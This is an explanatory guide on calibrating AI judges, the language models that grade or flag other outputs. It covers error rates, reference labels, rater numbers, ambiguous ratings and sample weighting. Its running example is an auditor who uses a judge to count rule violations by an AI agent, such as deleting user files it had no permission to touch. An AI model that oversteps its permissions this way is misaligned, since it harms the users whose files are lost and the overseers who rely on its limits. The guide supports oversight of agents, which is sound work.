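# Calibrating AI judges before their judgments are used as evidence

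## What it means to calibrate a model's judgments

An AI judge is a language model that rates, labels or compares items in place of a human. This practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), spread because human reading is slow and expensive. A judge can mark ten thousand exam answers overnight or read every log a software agent produces, but it also makes mistakes. Calibrating a judge means measuring the size and direction of those mistakes by comparing its verdicts with more trustworthy ones.

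A judge's output is a model-derived judgment. It can be a binary label, such as correct or incorrect; a score on a scale, such as 0 to 100; a preference for one of two answers; or a verdict with a stated probability, such as "violation, 80% sure".

Scores are easily mistaken for probabilities because the two look alike. The detector in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) produces scores that only rank items, so any rescaling that preserves their order would leave the paper's results unchanged. Its training also gives extra weight to the rarer class, which shifts the whole scale. A score of 0.8 means only that the detector ranks an item above one scored 0.7. The paper reports no calibration error for the detector on the ground that its scores are not probabilities.

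### When a judgment becomes evidence

When a developer uses an AI judge to find the most suspicious transcripts and read them first, the judge's mistakes waste a little time. Mistakes matter more when someone uses the judge's output as evidence for a claim.

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 transcripts, each recording what an AI agent did on one task, and must report how often the agent broke the rules. A judge reads all of them and flags 300, or 15%, as violations. The agent's actual violation rate in these transcripts is 15% only if the judge made no errors or its errors happened to cancel out.

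According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's outputs as the truth or apply rules of thumb, such as prompting the judge in several ways and pooling the answers, without modelling how unreliable the judge is.

Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that confidence in a decision is a property of the evidence behind it, not of the system under review. In their invented example, two hospitals run the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomized rollout, logs every case in which a clinician overrules it, watches for drift and keeps records that an outsider can check. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend a high-confidence decision to keep the model running. Similarly, if two auditors each have 300 flags from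 an AI judge, only an auditor who knows the judge's error rates can defend a high-confidence decision based on them.

### Two meanings of calibration

Papers on AI judges use the word "calibration" in two senses, and the difference matters for what the auditor can claim.

In metrology, the science of measurement, calibrating an instrument takes two steps, according to the international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012). First, someone compares the instrument's readings with the values of known standards under specified conditions, keeping track of the uncertainty in both. Second, they use the comparison to establish a rule for turning any new reading into a measurement result. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg high against certified weights. Once its owner knows this and subtracts 2 kg from each reading, the scale is calibrated, even though it still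 reads high.

JCGM's notes on calibration also apply to AI judges. They distinguish calibration from adjustment and from verification. Rewriting a judge's prompt until it agrees better with human labels is adjustment, and the judge must then be compared with human labels again. Verification checks that an item meets a set requirement, such as "at least 80% agreement with humans". A judge can meet that requirement without anyone knowing whether it flags too much or too little. JCGM also notes that people often mistake the comparison alone for calibration. An evaluation that reports its judge's agreement with humans but publishes uncorrected verdicts has done only the comparison.

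The JCGM definition concerns quantities such as mass, whereas "violation" is a category. Metrologists have begun to cover categories too. IUPAC's dictionary of terms for chemists has an entry for *examination calibration*, the process by which a person or device becomes able to assign categories after studying certified examples, as a birdwatcher does with certified pictures and sounds. This is closer to training than to measuring error, and the definition doesn't mention uncertainty, as a note to the entry points out. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition of the JCGM vocabulary that went to a ballot between April and July 2026, has a new chapter on categorical properties, with entries for examination calibration and examination uncertainty. For a judge that assigns labels, the practical equivalent of a known error is a pair of error rates, one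 for each class.

The other sense of the word comes from forecasting, where stated probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the word this way, to mean that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and criticizes users of LLM judges for assuming this match without checking it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats confidence as a measurement problem distinct from agreement with humans. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models as judges and likewise measured accuracy and confidence separately. Its metrics included expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy.

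The two senses of calibration are sometimes mixed. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) uses the term "measurement tool", which suggests the calibration of an instrument, but calls the tool perfectly calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. A reader could wrongly conclude that someone had measured the tool's bias and corrected for it, which is a different task.

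A judge can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a judge attaches 99% confidence to every verdict but is right only 80% of the time. If someone has measured its error rates in each class against trustworthy labels, an auditor can still use it as an instrument and ignore its stated confidence. Another judge might give every transcript a 15% probability of violation, in a collection where 15% do break a rule. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but because they are the same for every transcript, no comparison with a reference can make them informative about a particular transcript or about a collection with a different share of violations.

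### The error rates of a yes/no judge

For a judge with two possible verdicts, the comparison with a reference fits into a table of four counts, the confusion matrix. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate their method with a judge that errs on 10% of truly positive items and 30% of truly negative ones. Let "positive" mean that a transcript breaks a rule. On 100 transcripts that do and 100 that don't, such a judge would on average produce these counts:

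| Reference label | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| No violation | 30 (false positives) | 70 (true negatives) | 100 |

A reference label is a human or independently verified verdict, and the 200 transcripts that have both a reference label and a judge's verdict form a calibration set. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the judge flags, 90 of 100 or 0.9. Specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that the judge does not flag, 70 of 100 or 0.7. Prevalence, written θ, is the share of transcripts in the collection under study that are violations. It can't be calculated from the table, because whoever assembled the calibration set chose to include 100 violations and 100 harmless transcripts.

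The share of transcripts that a judge flags, p, has two sources: violations that it catches and harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake. On average, therefore,

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity).

If 5% of transcripts are violations, the judge in the table flags 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33, or 33% of all transcripts. That is more than six times the true share, and only about one flag in seven is correct. If 90% are violations, the same judge flags 84%, which is too few. At 75%, the judge misses 7.5 violations in every 100 transcripts and wrongly flags 7.5 harmless ones, so the reported share is correct even though 15 verdicts in 100 are wrong. Lee and colleagues derive the general rule: an imperfect judge that does better than chance reports too high a share when the true share is low, and too low a share when it is high. The point where overstatement turns into understatement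 depends on the judge's two error rates.

Rearranging the formula gives p = (1 − specificity) + J · θ, where J, known as Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is the slope that connects the true share with the flagged share. In the table J is 0.6, so if the true share rises by 10 points, the flagged share rises by 6. A judge without errors has a J of 1. When J is 0, the flagged share stays the same whatever the agent did, and the verdicts carry no information. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts every answer. Its sensitivity is 1 but its specificity is 0, so J is 0 and the judge reports 100% for every model. Sensitivity alone would not reveal this problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, takes J as the measure of a judge's quality and proposes it as a warning sign of when even corrected estimates are likely to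 be unreliable.

Someone who knows the judge's error rates can use the formula to correct a reported share. The auditor knows only the reported share, p = 15%, and not the judge's sensitivity, its specificity or the true share of runs with violations. A judge with a specificity of 0.85 would flag 15% of the runs if the agent never broke a rule. A judge that never raises a false alarm but misses half of all violations would also flag 15% if the agent broke a rule in 30% of its runs. The 300 flags fit both cases equally well. They do rule out a false alarm rate as high as that of the judge in the table, which would have flagged about 30% of the runs even if none contained a violation.

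### Consistency, agreement and correctness

Rerunning the judge without involving humans isn't enough to find the missing error rates, because a rerun exposes only random error. If the judge returns the same 300 flags, it is reliable in the sense that metrologists call repeatability, and if the flags change between runs, that is a problem worth knowing about. But systematic error, as JCGM defines it, stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated, so repetition alone won't reveal it.

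Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that a model can score consistently but correlate only weakly with human scores. Nine people and two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, but its correlation with the average human score was 0.275, where 1 would be perfect, and its scores were on average 23 points too high. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score all three times on 92.3% of the answers, with a correlation of 0.340. Both are small, old models, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would perform.

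The gap also appears in larger models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including models released as late as March 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 on agreement with themselves, but both markedly favoured answers based on their position. They point out that a judge that always chose the answer shown first would get a perfect score for consistency.

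Agreement among several judges does not show that they agree with humans either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The three were consistent with each other, but each correlated only weakly with the averaged human scores, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that "reliability is not validity". The weak correlations may partly reflect disagreement among the human graders, whose agreement on how comprehensive an answer was measured only 0.09, where 0 is chance level. The same judges matched the humans' occurrence labels in 96–98% of cases, so a judge can agree closely with humans on one question and poorly on another in the same study.

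A judge that agrees with humans can still be wrong. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth and assume that any disagreement among humans has been settled beforehand. That is reasonable when the question is what people prefer, but humans can be wrong about whether a proof is valid or whether an agent deleted a file it had no permission to touch. Norman and colleagues' results show how much this distinction may matter. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two answers experts preferred, Llama 3.3 70B matched the label 84.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%, excluding ties. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama matched 66.4% of the time and Gemini 96.4%. The two benchmarks contain different items, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, someone choosing between these two judges by their agreement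 with human preferences would have seen almost no difference.

### The calibration basis

An error rate applies to a particular judge under particular conditions, and anyone who relies on it needs to know both. The calibration basis is the record of the reference, the sample, the judge's version, its prompt, the date and the result. JCGM similarly requires that a physical instrument's documented link to a reference include when the reference was used.

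The prompt has to be in the record because small changes to it can greatly alter the result. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the worked examples in the judge's prompt. Examples skewed towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark, NExT-QA, and by 15.6 on another, with no gain in agreement with humans. An equal skew towards "no" caused no such distortion. The experiment tested one answering model with one judge, once per condition, so the size of the effect may differ for other judges.

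The judge's version matters for a similar reason. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B reversed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Releases of the larger MiniMax model reversed between 11.7% and 14.7%, so the rate differed even among judges with the same brand name. A calibration also can't be better than its reference labels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) acknowledges that its method for reducing judges' biases inherits the limitations of its human preference labels and may fail groups missing from the calibration data.

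*SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, reports how its judges were checked against human labels. The judges rated 21,600 responses. Three annotators independently labelled a sample of 1,000 using the same rubric, with 200 from each of the five ways the benchmark frames its requests. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority human label on 90.8% of the 997 usable cases, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.857. Agreement was lowest on covertly worded requests, which the overall figure doesn't show. Even a high agreement rate doesn't by itself give the sensitivity and specificity needed in the formula for p.

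The auditor with 300 flags can take the judge's version, the prompt and the date from the run's logs, but somebody has to read transcripts to get the reference and the sample.

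## Choosing the reference and collecting the labels

Before anyone reads a transcript, the auditor has to decide what will count as the right answer. Comparing the judge's answers with this reference won't reveal any errors the two share.

| Reference | What agreement with it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicated expert labels | The judge decides as qualified people do once they have settled their differences | Expensive; experts can share a mistake |
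| Crowd labels | The judge reacts as ordinary readers do | Questions that need specialist knowledge |
| Verifiable outcomes, such as tests, proofs and later events | The judge is right about a fact | Covers only what the check covers; later events may come too late |
| Planted defects | The judge notices a defect that somebody put there | Real defects may be harder to spot |
| A stronger model's verdicts | Two models agree | Mistakes that both models make |

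### Experts, crowds and checkable facts

Some questions don't need a panel. The file system shows whether an agent deleted a file, and a proof checker shows whether a formal proof is valid. These are the strongest references available, but a deletion record doesn't show whether the user had allowed it, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. The chemist Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, describes a course in which students check each of a chatbot's citations twice, once for whether the paper exists and once for whether it supports the claim. A database search is enough to answer the first question, but somebody has to read the paper to answer the second.

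When a label requires human judgment, the right people to provide it depend on the question. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that crowd workers can label simple images or the sentiment of a text but can't say whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Their employer, Forum AI, builds evaluations on expert panels, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Ordinary readers can also know things that experts don't. The software engineer Spurthi Tallam points out in a Hindustan Times opinion piece that an official can tell whether a chatbot quoted a government rule accurately, while a citizen can tell whether its instructions are possible to follow.

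Professional standing doesn't guarantee good labels either. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein's finding that expert intuition is valid where the environment has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Medical diagnosis may meet those conditions, but long-range political prediction doesn't. Forum AI therefore gives candidates pre-scored and ambiguous cases before they join a panel, and looks at how carefully they reason. The auditor could do the same with a few transcripts whose violations are well understood.

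### Planted defects

Planting a defect provides a known answer without a panel. Someone takes a case they have verified as sound, introduces one defect, and gives the judge both versions. The altered version tests whether the judge notices the defect, and the original tests whether it raises false alarms.

Lavinda tried this with a student laboratory exercise, the synthesis of adipic acid from cyclohexene. In the sound version, the quantities imply a yield of about 55.5%. She wrote five altered versions, including one with an impossibly large mass of product and one with 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres. In July 2026 she gave each version to the free ChatGPT website in a new conversation. She first asked for a routine evaluation, then told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check.

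The model found three of the five defects in response to the routine request, and had found all five after the message about the teaching assistant. One of the two it first missed was the volume in litres. It accepted the figure, rebuilt the calculation around it and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. It kept that yield even after it recognized the unit error, so Lavinda recommends scoring detection and repair separately. On the sound version, the same message led the model to raise speculative doubts, but it kept the correct yield.

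The pilot demonstrates a method but can't supply error rates. Lavinda ran each case once, scored the answers herself without blinding, and couldn't identify the model behind the website. Some altered versions also changed more than one thing. She had only one sound case, too few to estimate specificity, and she couldn't separate the effect of the teaching assistant's authority from the effect of asking again. Even so, the change between the first and second messages is a reason to run planted cases with the exact prompt the judge uses in production, because a prompt that hints at a problem might produce higher sensitivity than the judge has in ordinary use.

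The auditor could take transcripts verified as harmless and insert one forbidden action into each. If the judge misses blatant violations, the auditor can reject it without collecting more labels. A high detection rate is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, because real violations may be subtler than the planted ones or spread over many steps. Planted cases, like any hand-assembled set, also can't show how common violations are.

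### Why a stronger model is not a check on correctness

Using a stronger model as the reference is fast and cheap, but it only measures how much the two models agree. Suppose 100 transcripts in a collection contain violations, and the judge and the stronger model both catch the same 70 and miss the same 30. The judge's true sensitivity is 70%, but measured against the stronger model it is 100%, because the 30 missed violations are counted as harmless transcripts that the judge classified correctly.

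When two models disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) studied what AI agents should store in memory about their users. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 judge whether the source material supported 954 statements about invented users. On most kinds of statement, the two models found support at almost the same rate, 95.9% and 96.3%. On statements about a user's values and beliefs, Gemini found support for 84.0% and GPT-5 for 62.4%. Whether Gemini looks too lenient or GPT-5 too strict depends on which model is the reference. The researchers say that their comparison shows robustness across models, not correctness against human labels.

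They also tested Gemini on a small calibration set, labeling each item according to how they had built it. Supported statements restated the source, while unsupported ones contradicted it, invented something or added a plausible inference that the source didn't contain. A strong model settled the borderline cases, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. Gemini reached an F1 score of 0.967 on the remaining 67 cases and 0.900 on the 27 hard ones. F1 combines the share of unsupported statements that the judge caught with the share of statements it flagged that were actually unsupported, and a perfect score is 1. People reviewed the hard cases informally, but they didn't independently label the full set. Dropping the ambiguous cases may also have removed the kind of statement on which Gemini and GPT-5 differ most.

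A second model can still help find transcripts that people should read, such as those where it disagrees with the judge. But transcripts chosen this way are unusually difficult, so the judge's error rate on them will not match its error rate on the whole collection.

### Writing the rubric and labelling blind

Raters need a written rubric before they start, or they may judge answers by different criteria. Tallam imagines a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Adding reviewers wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because nobody has said what the answer was supposed to achieve.

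A useful rubric covers the cases people are likely to disagree on. Owolabi and colleagues saw that raters could confuse what a person enjoys with what a person believes in. They therefore specified in their rubric that activities alone don't establish a value, and required evidence such as a stated conviction or a trade-off the person made. The auditor's rubric needs similar rulings on whether a forbidden deletion counts if the system blocked it, and whether a violation still counts if the agent reported it and restored the file.

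The raters must then work without seeing the judge's verdicts. Tallam describes a controlled study, presented at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which crowd workers did subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's answer. When the researchers scored the same model against the assisted labels, it appeared to perform better. Tallam gives no figures, so her account supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

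Letting raters see the judge's verdict could distort a calibration. Suppose raters who can't see the verdict would disagree with the judge on 20 of every 100 transcripts. If they can see it and defer to it in half of those cases, measured agreement rises from 80% to 90% even though the judge hasn't improved.

The calibration set needs transcripts from among the 1,700 that the judge didn't flag, mixed in random order with flagged ones. If the auditor hands over only the 300 flagged transcripts, the raters can guess why they got them, even with the verdict hidden. Those transcripts also can't contain any violation that the judge missed.

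### How many raters an item needs

With a fixed budget, each additional rater per transcript means fewer transcripts. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with a simulator. The simulator gives each item its own probabilities for the possible labels, fitted to real datasets. It draws the human labels and model A's answers from those probabilities. Model B's answers come from the same probabilities mixed with random noise, so A is better by design. The simulator then tests whether the human labels are enough to show that A is better. The researchers varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the raters per item from 1 to 500, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times.

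They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer with the most common human label. Total variation compares the whole spread of answers, so a 60–40 split counts as different from a 90–10 split. The table lists the smallest budget at which A's advantage was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05) when B contained 30% noise, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

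| Items | Labels needed for accuracy | Raters per item | Labels needed for total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media comments, toxic or not | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot conversations, rated for safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Texts rated for offensiveness in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

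For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets, and adding more could make the results worse. In simulations of the toxic comments with 20% noise and 2,500 labels, A scored higher than B 86% of the time when one rater labelled each of 2,500 items, but only 23% of the time when 250 raters labelled each of ten. The researchers explain that with many answers per item, the most common answer becomes stable, and B's is then usually the same as A's. Total variation worked best with dozens or hundreds of raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible at the same cost.

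Korn and Welty (2026), two of the researchers, summarize the work for a general audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough. This advice is for capturing the range of human opinion. For matching the majority, the article recommends more items rather than more raters. The figures in the table don't transfer directly to a calibration set, because a thousand labels at 120 raters per item cover only about eight comments, far too few to estimate a judge's error rates. The researchers haven't yet tested their recommendations on newly collected labels.

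Relying on a single rater is also riskier when an auditor calibrates a judge than when researchers rank two models. Noise in the human labels affects both models in a ranking, but in a calibration it counts as the judge's error. Suppose 10% of transcripts contain violations, a perfect judge flags exactly those, and a single rater mislabels 5% of the violations and 5% of the harmless transcripts. Per 1,000 transcripts, the rater marks 95 of the 100 real violations and 45 harmless transcripts as violations. The judge flags only 95 of those 140, so its measured sensitivity is 68% instead of 100%. If three such raters make their mistakes independently and the majority decides, the measured sensitivity rises to about 94%.

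Real raters' mistakes aren't fully independent, since a strict rater tends to be strict on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) takes this into account. Doing so raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for the chatbot safety conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments. These figures again come from comparisons of models, but they are a reason to record who gave each label and to divide each type of transcript among several raters.

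For a yes/no question about rule violations, it is reasonable to have two people label every transcript in the calibration set and a third read the ones they disagree on. Disagreement with the judge should never be the reason for a third reading. If the auditor rechecks only the labels that conflict with the judge's verdict, mistakes that a rater and the judge share stay in the reference, and most corrections favour the judge.

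### Settling disagreements and holding items back

Before settling disagreements, the auditor should record how often the raters agreed, because the final labels won't show it. According to Tallam, an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long generated texts found that more than half didn't report whether their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

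The right response depends on why the raters differed. If one of them overlooked a line in the transcript, someone can correct the label. If the rubric doesn't cover the case, the auditor has to amend it and recheck the transcripts already labelled. At Forum AI, a senior expert settles each disputed item, and the staff revise any standard that keeps causing disputes. Disputes that remain because, in the company's view, reasonable experts hold different positions go to a larger group of experts, who decide by majority vote only if they can't agree. Two Forum AI experts judged whether AI-written news answers were neutral, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The company's AI judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus.

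Once the labels are final, developers will want to use them to improve the judge's prompt. Goldfarb and colleagues allow this as long as the standards stay fixed. Otherwise a developer could raise the judge's agreement by redefining a violation as whatever the judge tends to flag.

The items used to tune a judge can't also be used for the final measurement. If a developer reads the judge's mistakes on 200 transcripts and rewrites the prompt until most of them disappear, the prompt is partly fitted to those 200, and the judge's error rate on them will probably be lower than on transcripts not used for tuning. The auditor should therefore set some labelled transcripts aside at the start and run the finished judge on them once. If the result leads to another change of prompt, those transcripts have become tuning material too, and the next measurement needs new ones. Tallam adds that items can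 be unseen without being representative. If the held-back set contained only unusual cases, the auditor couldn't use it to measure how the judge performs on routine transcripts.

### When competent raters still disagree

Some disagreements remain even with a careful rubric because an item supports more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Even a single rater may find a comment toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Most labelling tasks force that rater to pick one answer. Raters can instead give response sets, marking every answer they consider reasonable.

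Forcing raters to choose one label loses information that adding more raters can't restore. Suppose 100 people read each of two comments. For the first, 40 people consider only "toxic" reasonable and 60 consider only "not toxic" reasonable. For the second, 20 accept only "toxic", 40 accept only "not toxic" and 40 accept both. If those who accept both choose at random, each comment gets about 40 votes for "toxic" and 60 for "not toxic". Yet 60 people accept "toxic" for the second comment, compared with 40 for the first. A moderator who removes comments that most people could reasonably call toxic should remove only the second, but can't tell which one that is from the votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people rate, forced answers can reveal which sets of labels raters consider reasonable only if the task has an option for every set a rater might hold.

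This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people who accept both answers usually pick "not toxic" when forced to choose, while a judge that also accepts both usually picks "toxic". Scoring against the forced labels counts each such disagreement as an error, although the judge and the people accept the same answers. Another judge that usually picks "not toxic" in these cases can score better, even if it gets more of the clear cases wrong.

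Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen using forced labels performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen using response sets. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight when measured against forced labels. Mistral Small was the best when measured against response sets, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

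An earlier version of the paper shows how much such a ranking can depend on an assumption. The toxicity dataset contained only forced answers, and one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic". If they assumed 20%, Claude's decisions matched those based on the human ratings for 68% of comments, and Mistral Small's matched for 52%. If they assumed 30%, Claude's matched for 55% and Mistral Small's for 84%. The forced labels therefore couldn't establish which model was the better judge. Both models are now old, but the problem lies in the labels and would affect newer judges too.

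When raters disagree, the auditor can take a majority vote if the question has one right answer and the disagreement comes from some raters' mistakes. A majority vote is misleading when the item is ambiguous, because a 51–49 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label. Keeping the full distribution of labels preserves this difference, but it takes many raters per item and still has the weakness of forced answers. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues recommended comparing distributions when only forced answers exist, but in the later version they found that this too can select the wrong judge.

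Response sets prevent the problem, and adding one option is often enough. For a yes/no question, Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. This can also save money. In their simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as good for selecting judges as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

The auditor could let both the raters and the judge choose between "violation", "no violation" and "depends on how one reads the rule". Suppose the rule forbids deleting the user's files, and an agent deletes a temporary file that it created in the user's folder. Whoever is responsible for the rule should decide whether that counts as a violation, not a majority of hired raters. Until they decide, the auditor can report the violation rate both with and without the disputed transcripts.

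## Measuring how far the judge agrees with the reference

Suppose the auditor randomly draws 150 of the 300 transcripts the judge flagged and 150 of the 1,700 it didn't. Raters label all of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find a violation in 105 of the flagged transcripts and in 5 of the unflagged ones.

| Reference label | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
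| Violation | 105 | 5 | 110 |
| No violation | 45 | 145 | 190 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Calculating the judge's error rates directly from the rows gives badly wrong figures, even though every label in the table is right. Sensitivity would be 105 of 110, or 95%, and specificity would be 145 of 190, or 76%.

### Weighting the sample

The auditor chose transcripts by the judge's verdict, and took half of the flagged ones but fewer than one in eleven of the others. Each labelled transcript from the flagged group therefore stands for 2 transcripts in the collection, and each one from the unflagged group stands for 11.3 (1,700 ÷ 150). Multiplying the counts by these weights gives an estimate for all 2,000:

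| Reference label | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 210 | 57 | 267 |
| No violation | 90 | 1,643 | 1,733 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is now 79% (210 of 267), and specificity is 95% (1,643 of 1,733). The judge misses about one violation in five, compared with one in twenty in the unweighted table.

A sample drawn by verdict gives correct shares within each column. Here, 70% of the flags are right and 3.3% of the unflagged transcripts contain a violation. Sensitivity and specificity combine the two columns, so without weights they depend on how many transcripts the auditor took from each. If the raters had labelled all 300 flagged transcripts and the same 150 unflagged ones, the unweighted sensitivity of the same judge would have been 98%.

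Drawing by verdict is still sensible, because a simple random sample of 300 would need no weights but would contain only about 40 violations. The auditor just has to record how many transcripts were in each group.

The estimate is fragile because the raters found only five missed violations, and each is weighted to count for more than eleven. A 95% confidence interval for 5 in 150 runs from about 1.4% to 7.6%, or between 24 and 129 missed violations in the collection. Even if the figure for the flagged transcripts were exact, sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 90%. Labeling more of the unflagged transcripts would improve the estimate most.

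Testing a tool on equal numbers of each verdict can make its recall look higher than it would be in ordinary use. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts legal answers and a tool that checks whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it. The validation sample contained 37 claims from each of the tool's four verdicts, and two annotators with legal training agreed on the label for 131 of the 148. As a detector of claims that need attention, the tool had a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 0.80 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.88. These rates are consistent with 77 correct flags out of 96 and 11 misses among the other 35 claims, which the tool had marked as "supported". That would mean nearly a third of those "supported" verdicts were wrong. If 80% of the tool's verdicts in ordinary use were "supported", and the error rates among flagged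 and supported claims stayed the same, its recall would be about 39%.

### What each statistic measures

The auditor needs sensitivity and specificity to correct the reported rate, but most papers on AI judges report other measures. In the table, J stands for the judge's scores and H for the human reference scores.

| Statistic | Formula | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
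| Raw agreement, pₒ | Matching labels ÷ all labels | How often do the two give the same label? | A judge that ignores a rare class |
| Cohen's kappa, κ | (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₑ is the agreement expected by chance | How far above chance do two raters agree? | Whether the judge flags too much or too little |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − Σ(w × observed share) ÷ Σ(w × share expected by chance), where w grows with the gap between two scores | The same for an ordered scale, with large gaps counting for more | Trouble in a thinly populated part of the scale |
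| Krippendorff's alpha, α | 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance | How well does a whole group of raters agree, even with labels missing? | Which rater is out of step |
| Pearson correlation, r | Covariance of J and H ÷ (standard deviation of J × standard deviation of H) | Do the judge's scores rise and fall with the reference? | A constant offset |
| Mean offset | Average of J − H | Does the judge score too high or too low on average? | Errors that cancel out |
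| Sensitivity and specificity | Correct verdicts in a class ÷ all items in that class | How often is the judge right about violations, and about harmless items? | Errors concentrated in one kind of item |

After weighting, the auditor's judge agrees with the raters on 93% of the collection. A judge that never flagged anything would still agree with them on 87%, because most transcripts are harmless.

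Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 15% of transcripts, and by the weighted count about 13% contain a violation. If the judge and the reference assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both say "violation" 2% of the time and both say "no violation" 74% of the time, so they would agree on about 76% of transcripts. The observed agreement is 0.927, so the judge's kappa is (0.927 − 0.757) ÷ (1 − 0.757), or 0.70. This puts its agreement 70% of the way from chance to perfect, while the judge that never flags a transcript has a kappa of 0.

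Without weights, kappa would have been 0.67. This differs little from the weighted value, even though the unweighted sensitivity was 16 points too high and the specificity 19 points too low. Kappa treats a missed violation and a false alarm alike, and here these two errors in sensitivity and specificity roughly offset each other. The auditor might therefore wrongly conclude from kappa that the sampling hardly mattered.

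Kappa also changes with the share of transcripts that contain a violation. A judge with these error rates has a kappa of 0.74 when half the transcripts contain a violation and 0.34 when 2% do, although its raw agreement is slightly higher in the second case, at 94%. When one label is rare, a very small number of disagreements can change kappa a lot. *SciIntBench*, the benchmark on research integrity, includes 200 human-labelled responses to harmless requests, almost all of them helpful. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the majority human label on two of them and had a kappa of 0.870, while Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on three out of 199 and had a kappa of 0.792.

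### Correlation and offset

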